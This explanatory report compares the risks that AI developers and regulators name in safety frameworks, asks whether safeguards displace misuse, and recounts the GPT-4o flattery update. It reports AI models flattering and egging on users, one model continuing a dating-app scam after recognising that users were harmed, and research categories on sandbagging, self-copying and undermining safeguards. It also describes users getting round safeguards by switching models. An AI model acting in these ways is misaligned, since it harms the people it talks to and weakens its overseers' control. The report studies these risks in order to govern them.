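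Many companies that make DNA to order also check requests against lists of sequences of concern, and they face a similar question about how to combine those lists with a judgement of the customer's purpose.

### What decides how much harm moves

The five conditions for chemical substitution apply here too, except that the substitute doesn't have to be legal, as it does for a paper mill. Someone already prepared to break the law needs only a substitute that is less likely to lead to detection or serious punishment. Broadening the wording of a ban therefore does less to stop determined offenders than it does to stop companies, unless police, customs officers or inspectors can enforce the wider ban.

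Displacement is likely to be complete, or nearly so, when people have a lasting aim that several methods serve about equally well. For example, a group that takes hostages to win the release of prisoners can seize a building instead of an aircraft. Similarly, demand for an addictive drug persists, and the drug can be produced in another country.

Displacement is partial when the alternative is more expensive, less effective or harder to learn, because some people give up and others need time to find new suppliers or skills. Displacement may not happen at all when the motive depended on a particular opportunity, as with a teenager who bought legal highs because a shop on the high street sold them. Harms the control doesn't target can even fall if they also depend on something it removes, or if offenders are unsure what it covers and avoid more than they need to.

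The same control can have all these effects on different people. After the British Act, many young adults stopped using new psychoactive substances, while prisoners kept using them and some homeless users moved to older drugs. An average across the whole population would not show which group still had most of the harm.

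## Which risks do AI safety frameworks name, and how are they chosen?

AI developers mostly choose for themselves which harms to name in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out their strictest safeguards. The European Union and California have since drawn up their own lists. All the lists include biological and chemical weapons and, in some form, AI that escapes human control. The lists differ on manipulation and on how bad a harm has to be to count.

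Unlike chemical lists, which name substances, AI safety frameworks name harms, so a model as a whole is neither listed nor unlisted. The same model can be tightly restricted in answering questions about viruses and much less restricted in writing advertisements.

### From a named risk to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how an AI system would help them. For biological weapons, the model might describe someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the practical knowledge. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the first biological and chemical threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021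 offered.

OpenAI's biological tests cover the development of a weapon from the first idea to its release, including troubleshooting in the laboratory. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what an attacker could get out of it. They run automated tests first, and experts or laboratory studies can then check the results. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

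A model that reaches the threshold needs two kinds of safeguards. The developer restricts its use by training it to refuse dangerous requests, screening conversations, or limiting some abilities to vetted users. The developer also protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who steals them can remove the other safeguards.

OpenAI's model Astra went through these steps in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own.

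OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known security flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on that test too, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

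On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and it released the model two days later. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had also trained the model to resist misuse. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

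Safeguards like these can require considerable computing power and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The company also stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, partly because of a separate security incident.

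### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI's framework has three "tracked categories", each with two thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes every step of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
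| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making progress five times as fast for several months |

A model that reaches High in either of the first two categories needs safeguards against misuse before release, as well as stronger security. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the stronger security. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

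*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do at the Critical level. The company seems to have settled much of this only when it had to for Astra. It continued smaller-scale work on the model in the meantime, so whether it followed its own rule depends on whether its new controls already counted as adequate. The critique also objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

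To become a tracked category, a risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria:

1. It is plausible, with an identifiable path from the AI system to the harm.
2. It is measurable, so that tests can closely track the potential for harm.
3. It is severe, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. It is net new. Nobody could cause the same harm on that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools that existed before advanced AI.
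5. It is instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the damage at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

In a hypothetical fraud, criminals use AI to clone voices, phone older people and pose as relatives in trouble, stealing 20 billion dollars a year. The path to harm is plausible. The risk is partly measurable, since testers can score how convincing the calls are but would struggle to predict the losses. It may also be net new, because people ran this scam by hand long before 2021 but could not make millions of calls so cheaply.

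However, the fraud fails the severity criterion, because its 20 billion dollars in losses would have to be at least ten times larger. It probably fails the last criterion too, because the losses build up over many small thefts and banks could respond by delaying suspicious transfers. Even if the losses grew tenfold, the gradual damage might keep the fraud off the list. The fraud would then be a near-equivalent of cyberattack, since both let criminals steal on a large scale but only cyberattack has a threshold.

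There is a reasonable case for such a demanding bar. OpenAI wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Expert testing is slow and expensive, and a long list could leave less of it for pandemics. But the criteria also exclude risks that are gradual or hard to measure, even if they are enormous.

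For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories in 2025, although a nuclear attack would easily meet the severity threshold. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that builders also face formidable physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons and tests whether they do.

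Nuclear and radiological risk is now one of five "research categories", which OpenAI studies without applying the full system of thresholds. The others concern the behaviour of the model itself:

- acting for long periods without human direction;
- "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in tests;
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources;
- undermining the safeguards placed on it.

Some of these could become tracked categories once OpenAI has better threat models and tests. Sandbagging also matters for the existing categories, because a model that hides its abilities could pass a biological weapons test it should fail.

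The tests for a tracked category can cover less than its name suggests. OpenAI prioritises biological tests over chemical ones because a biological attack could be worse, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. A model that is unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might therefore look safer than it is.

OpenAI published this version in April 2025 and expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was working on a framework for safety practices during training. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 do not include a new version.

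### Google's new lower thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It names four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats;
- cyberattack;
- harmful manipulation;
- AI research and misalignment.

For each domain, Google works out the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so, which it calls a critical capability level. In AI research, for instance, a model reaches the highest level if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

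The April 2026 version of Google's framework added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers models that help people with low to medium resources carry out smaller-scale CBRN attacks. Another covers models that understand their surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Cyberattack and manipulation do not have a lower level yet. The change makes the existing list more sensitive but does not add a new kind of harm.

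If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to any scenario Google has identified. This reasoning is sound if those are the right scenarios, but the tests would not detect a severe harm that works in some other way, and the model would still pass. Google acknowledges that the list may be incomplete and continues to look for other domains. The rule applies only to the risks the framework is meant to handle, since other company policies cover lesser harms.

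### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. The higher one covers models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

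Another threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system might sabotage the training or safety testing of its successors, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now it tests only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. As with nuclear weapons at OpenAI, how much of a named risk a company tests depends partly on what it can measure.

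Even the AI research tests have become hard to interpret. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out increasingly required subjective judgement. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage rather than rely on that judgement alone.

Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument may be right about competition, but under this policy, crossing a threshold does not automatically bind Anthropic to the safeguards it recommends for everyone.

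Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. European authorities, by contrast, took nine years to put BPS on the Candidate List after marking it for closer evaluation. A company can respond to a new danger far more quickly than a chemicals regulator, but it can drop a risk just as quickly, without a public consultation.

### The risks named in European and Californian rules

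The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies that sign the chapter must assess these four and look for others.

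California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

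- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something in the same way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule can exclude harms that are spread across many incidents. The hypothetical telephone fraud would cost twenty times California's minimum every year, but each theft would be a separate incident with a loss of perhaps a few thousand dollars.

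In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers all four of the EU's named risks and sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in losses, far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the *Preparedness Framework*.

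The lower legal bar has made little difference to the thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two of the three tiers in the compliance document repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly. The cybersecurity tiers are also very close. A lower legal bar therefore doesn't necessarily bring safeguards into force earlier.

| List | Risks named | How severe the harm must be |
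|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google, April 2026 | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe", with lower levels for "significant" harm in some domains |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Generally, threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems |
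| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Large-scale harm, with no fixed number |
| SB 53, 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars, in one incident |

OpenAI's criteria are in some ways narrower than the EU's grounds for listing a chemical, and in other ways more precautionary. REACH requires no minimum number of victims and has no equivalent of the "net new" test, so a long-known hazard such as n-hexane can still join the Candidate List. REACH's third ground, "equivalent level of concern", can also cover harms outside the other two, whereas a risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to qualify for tracking. The closest match is between "irremediable" harm and persistence. Both OpenAI and REACH authorities can act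 before anyone has been hurt, but OpenAI can restrict a model because of what it might help someone do, while REACH authorities first need evidence that the substance itself is hazardous.

### How persuasion left one list and manipulation joined two others

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and models' ability to act autonomously. The April 2025 version removed persuasion, mainly because its risks did not fit OpenAI's criteria, which require a specific kind of severe harm. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards that show where an image or video came from.

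OpenAI dropped the category, but it still prohibits the use of its products for manipulating political views, political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to sway public opinion, and continues to study how its models affect users emotionally.

The case for keeping persuasion on the list is that manipulation can do great damage without producing an obvious disaster. If false messages helped to start ethnic violence or overturn an election, investigators would find it very hard to determine how much a particular model had contributed. Under criteria that favour a clear path and immediate damage, the harm would look small or uncertain even if it was neither. Removing the category also removed a threshold that could have delayed a model's release, whereas investigations of misuse normally begin after release.

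Other bodies did the opposite within months. The EU Code, published in July 2025, included harmful manipulation among its four risks, and Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. A model meets Google's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change considerably.

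Google agrees that manipulation tends to do its damage more slowly than some other kinds of misuse, and that society can defend itself. It still includes the category, but for these reasons does not demand the most expensive security for the model. OpenAI and Google therefore disagree more about what a safety framework is for than about the nature of the harm.

OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in its compliance framework of May 2026, probably because of European rules, since California's definition does not include manipulation among its dangers. The framework sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI is still developing a way to assess manipulation and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

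A good argument for relying on monitoring is that a persuasive paragraph can look the same whether a charity or a foreign intelligence service asked for it, so the signs of an influence operation may appear only in how many accounts post the text and who controls them. But monitoring can't prevent the first uses of a new ability, and without a threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what level of manipulative skill would lead the company to hold back a model.

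### Unlisted does not mean unregulated

All three developers say their frameworks are only part of their safety work. Anthropic addresses non-catastrophic concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Google has a wider set of safety practices, and OpenAI says it also works on many harms below its framework's severity threshold. The developers therefore have two tiers of safeguards, with a framework for a few extreme risks and ordinary safety policies for everything else.

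The ordinary tier includes many risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers self-harm, violence, hateful images and how models that can take actions handle harmful requests. One group of tests is for users under 18, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six areas tested, which include eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also handled requests to commit fraud better, so the telephone scam that does not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking still falls under its ordinary safeguards.

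These tests use difficult conversations, many drawn from real use. The scores help OpenAI compare models, but they do not measure how often a typical user gets a harmful answer.

Chemicals law has a similar second tier, because REACH's registration duty also covers substances not on the Candidate List. BPS was therefore always subject to some regulation in Europe, even though the limit on BPA in receipts did not apply to it. Ordinary safeguards likewise apply to unlisted AI harms, so the practical question is how much weaker they are than the safeguards for listed ones.

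When a model reaches a tracked threshold, OpenAI's staff must justify its release in a report on each way the severe harm could happen, the safeguard against it and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. For ordinary harms, OpenAI also checks that the model meets its internal safety standard, but the framework's public thresholds do not apply. A finding that Astra handles eating disorders better than the last model shows progress, but it does not establish that Astra handles them well enough.

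The ordinary tier has the advantages that it can address harm to a single person, it applies to models far below any threshold, and a company can change a usage policy without first proving that thousands of lives are at stake. When OpenAI moved persuasion to this tier, it kept its prohibitions but removed the threshold that could hold back a release.

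## Do safeguards for named AI risks push misuse into other areas?

Safeguards that are stronger for listed harms than for unlisted ones may give some people a reason to change what they do. The displacement claim is that when a developer blocks help with a listed harm, the same people, or others, commit more of an unlisted harm than they otherwise would have. A rise in fraud alone would not support this claim, because fraud may have been rising anyway. A hacker switching to a less guarded model would not support it either if the hacker kept hacking.

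### Another model or another harm

When a model refuses a request, the user can give up, take the request to another model or turn to a different harm. Changing models resembles buying BPA from a supplier outside the law's reach, while turning to a different harm resembles replacing BPA with BPS. The two need different remedies, because a longer list at one company would not stop people from taking a listed request to its competitor, and common rules for all companies that covered only weapons and cyberattack would not stop a hacker from turning to fraud.

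Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, make it harder to stop people from switching models. No company can close the user's account or screen the conversations. Switching can still reduce harm, though, if the new model is less capable.

### Three kinds of user

Whether a blocked user turns to a different harm depends largely on what the user wants. The five conditions for chemical substitution give different answers for someone after money, someone after a particular weapon and someone who wants to hurt people by any means:

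| Condition | Money | A particular weapon | Harm of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand persists | Yes | Yes | Often |
| A near-equivalent exists | Yes, other crimes also pay | Rarely | Yes |
| Switching is cheap | Often | No | Cheap to ask about, often hard to carry out |
| The near-equivalent has lighter safeguards | Usually, if it is fraud | Seldom relevant | Usually, if it is a conventional weapon |
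| It is comparably harmful | Sometimes | Seldom relevant | Usually far less than a pandemic |

A criminal who breaks into company computers for ransom mainly wants money. If models stop helping with break-ins, the criminal might earn as much from romance scams and can launder the money in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling schemes and for impersonating the police. OpenAI notes that organised criminals rarely keep to one type of scam. Switching between scams therefore seems easy, but moving from hacking to scams requires different skills. Safeguards against biological weapons should push hardly any misuse into other areas, because few criminals use pathogens to make money.

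Biological safeguards are least likely to push misuse towards unlisted harms among the people they are most meant to stop. A laboratory that wants a particular virus cannot achieve that aim through an unrelated harm such as a dating scam. If a model refuses to help, the laboratory will probably try another model, do the work without AI or give up.

Someone who wants to hurt people by any means most resembles the terrorists who turned to kidnapping and assassination after airports installed metal detectors. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen, this person might turn to explosives. The safeguard would then have displaced the misuse, but if the bomb killed ten people and the pathogen would have killed ten thousand, the safeguard would still have prevented nearly all of the harm.

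### Fraud, extortion and propaganda

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattack, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). Surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and distillation have no domain of their own in the company frameworks described earlier. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the figures measure the size of individual operations, not how common each kind of misuse is.

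In the largest fraud case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised in its reasoning that users were being harmed, including some who had disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character.

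This is a case of omission, since nothing in it suggests that the studio turned to dating apps because Claude had refused to help with something worse. Romance scammers had already used Claude in 2025 through a service that wrote their messages.

Extortion is harder to classify because it often begins with a cyberattack, which OpenAI and Google list as a risk. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal network, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it online to press for a ransom. They used Claude for much of their work. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable model lines, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Those safeguards may have kept criminals on weaker models, where they continued hacking.

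Displacement requires the listed harm to fall first, and there is little sign that cyberattacks have fallen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from experimenting with AI to using it on an industrial scale. In May 2026 Google also reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about) that it believes was developed with the help of AI.

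Counts of banned accounts cannot establish a trend either. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to build attack tools. But the number of bans also rises when a company hires more investigators or improves its detection.

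Influence operations are a useful case because OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Blaming the change in OpenAI's framework for such campaigns would require more evidence, because OpenAI had been reporting this kind of misuse since 2024, when persuasion was still on its list.

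The operations also vary widely in size, and many reach few people. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the content drew little visible response. The two campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also drew little response. Nobody has shown that the people behind any of these campaigns first sought help with a listed harm, so where a framework leaves out manipulation, these cases also count as omission.

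### Users who changed models

Good evidence shows that safeguards lead some people to switch models. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked requests to Claude for help with a grant application that proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer arranged for other companies' models to handle requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results.

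In another case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, far less than a more capable model could have given. The safeguard seems to have reduced harm even though the researcher kept using Claude.

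The clearest evidence of motive comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic's safeguards made the copying less effective, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic reports that they chose these models expressly because they considered their safeguards weaker.

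All three wanted the same thing after the change as before, as one would expect of people with a particular goal, although Anthropic does not claim that the biologists intended harm. Similarly, an influence campaign linked to Chinese law enforcement continued with other tools after OpenAI's models refused some requests, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. People who already use several models can switch especially easily, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that using several models was becoming more common.

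### Gaps around the biological and weapons safeguards

Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the biological filter let most of the work through. Anthropic says it designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become either painkillers or poisons. Their work shows that omission can occur within a named risk domain if safeguards cover only part of it. It does not show displacement, because there is no sign that either researcher turned to toxins after being refused help with viruses.

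Conventional weapons are a near-equivalent of the chemical and biological weapons on the lists. Anthropic describes six cases (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) and treats the category as newly identified since November 2025. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The four groups that were developing weapons already had relevant expertise and equipment, so it is unlikely that they chose rockets or drones because Claude would not help with biological weapons.

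Anthropic has since introduced filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It extended its safeguards after finding the misuse, much as the EU listed BPS after the chemical had spread through receipt paper. Anthropic's delay was much shorter, at least from the time it identified the problem.

### Sexual images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them wearing very little. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying users, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

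This harm does not appear in any of the company frameworks or legal lists described earlier. The regulators in Britain and the EU could act anyway because their laws on illegal content and online platforms cover it, regardless of which risks an AI developer chooses to list.

The Grok case is a clear example of omission. It would be displacement only if people made sexual images because an AI system had refused to help them with a weapon or a cyberattack, which seems far-fetched. Diversion of effort is more plausible, since Grok's developer, xAI, might have moved staff or testing from image safety to listed risks. But a decision to offer a permissive image tool would explain the abuse just as well, and only xAI's staffing and testing records could distinguish the two explanations.

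Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-made sexual images, scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The report's own focus also narrowed, from a 2025 edition that covered bias, privacy and copyright to a 2026 edition that concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. They made this choice openly and pointed to a United Nations panel that covers broader concerns, so the change does not establish that overall attention to those subjects fell.

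### Could the safeguards reduce other misuse?

Some controls apply to a whole account rather than to one subject. When Google disables an account for malicious use of its Gemini models, the user can no longer use that account for anything else. If the user had been planning both a cyberattack and a fraud, a ban for the cyberattack could also prevent the fraud, which would be a diffusion of benefits.

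People with very different aims often buy access from the same kinds of unauthorised reseller. The dating-app studio did, and so did a researcher who used Claude to draft a grant application on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. That researcher's reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers. Closing a reseller because of one customer cuts off the others too, whatever they were doing.

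Anthropic can also require people to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. It banned the two toxin researchers under its rule on unsupported countries, although the biological filter had let most of their work through.

These examples support general account controls more than safeguards for listed risks. Anthropic describes its identity checks as a response to distillation and misuse from unsupported countries, and distillation is not a named risk domain. The benefits of these controls may also be temporary. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of a ban.

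### A test for displacement

The cases above cannot settle whether displacement happens, because none includes rates of listed and unlisted misuse before and after a safeguard. A proper test would compare changes in those rates at the company that introduced the safeguard with changes at a similar company that did not.

The best start date for a comparison would be the day a company adds a filter to a model already in use. The release of a new model would be a poor choice because abilities and safeguards change at the same time. OpenAI's tightening of security around Astra in August 2026 would also be a poor choice, because it mostly changed internal controls on a model the public could not yet use. Cyberattacks would be a better subject than biological weapons, which people ask about too rarely for a reliable comparison.

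Researchers would also need to measure misuse in the same way before and after a new filter starts. The filter flags more conversations, so counting flagged conversations could make misuse appear to rise on the day it starts. Researchers could instead use the same automated classifier to sort random samples from both periods, and reviewers who did not know the dates could check a portion of its results. The count should include only conversations in which the model gave harmful help.

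Suppose companies A and B handle the same number of conversations. Company A adds a cyberattack filter, while B changes nothing. Over the next six months, fraud grows at both companies for reasons unrelated to the filter. The table uses invented numbers to show how many cases of harmful help per million conversations each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | A: cyberattack | A: fraud | B: cyberattack | B: fraud |
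|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| After: nobody moves | 40 | 220 | 100 | 220 |
| After: some turn to fraud | 40 | 250 | 100 | 220 |
| After: some move to company B | 40 | 220 | 140 | 220 |
| After: diffusion of benefits | 40 | 190 | 100 | 220 |
| After: diversion of effort | 40 | 250 | 100 | 220 |

If some hackers turn to fraud, fraud rises by 50 at A and by 20 at B. Fraud therefore rises by 30 more at A than at B, while cyberattacks at A fall by 60. The displacement ratio is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, which means one additional fraud for every two cyberattacks avoided. With diffusion of benefits, fraud at A falls by 10 when it would otherwise have risen by 20, so the ratio is −30 ÷ 60, or −0.5.

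If hackers move to company B, 40 of the 60 cyberattacks that A avoided reappear there, so the net fall is only 20. If researchers used B as the comparison, they would assume that cyberattacks at A would also have risen by 40 without the filter, and would credit the filter with a fall of 100 instead of 20. To estimate the background trend, they would need a third company that the blocked users could not easily turn to.

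Displacement and diversion of effort produce the same totals in this example, but the extra fraud comes from different people. If hackers are turning to fraud, the extra fraud should come mainly from users whom the filter blocked. If A has moved its fraud investigators to work on stopping cyberattacks, the extra fraud should also come from users who never tried to hack anything, and A should take longer to ban fraudsters. A's account and staffing records could help to distinguish the two explanations.

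The test would need about 7.6 million conversations from each company in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an extra 30 frauds per million at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This assumes that the conversations are independent. A single gang can produce thousands of conversations, so the real number would be higher.

Company data would also miss anyone who moved to an open-weight model. Police reports of fraud and insurers' records of ransom claims could show whether total harm changed, although victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI. Those records would also help measure the severity of harm, which the displacement ratio does not measure.

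## Do models tested on named risks fail in ways nobody listed?

A model can do harm that neither its user nor its developer wants. Something like displacement could still happen in these cases, even though nobody is looking for a gap in the safeguards, as a hacker or a fraudster might. All of a model's behaviour comes from the same weights, so training that suppresses a listed fault might also reduce or worsen an unlisted one. Omission is also possible, because tests can miss faults they were not designed to find.

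### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

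The update had done well in OpenAI's checks. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It checked its most advanced models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A small group of users tried the update and liked it.

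None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have caused the flattery. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The flattery was a side effect of training for user approval, but it was not displacement, because the new reward was not meant to control a listed harm.

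Earlier the same month, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its safety framework. Keeping the category would probably not have helped, because the persuasion tests measured how well a model could change people's minds, and the flattering model mostly agreed with them.

OpenAI admitted that its reviews of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its reviews of tracked risks. This is direct evidence that general behaviour received weaker review, but not that tracked risks drew effort away from it.

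### New tests and lawsuits

After the withdrawal, OpenAI extended its list of risks. It promised to add tests for flattery before release and said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even if the evidence was partly a matter of judgement. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

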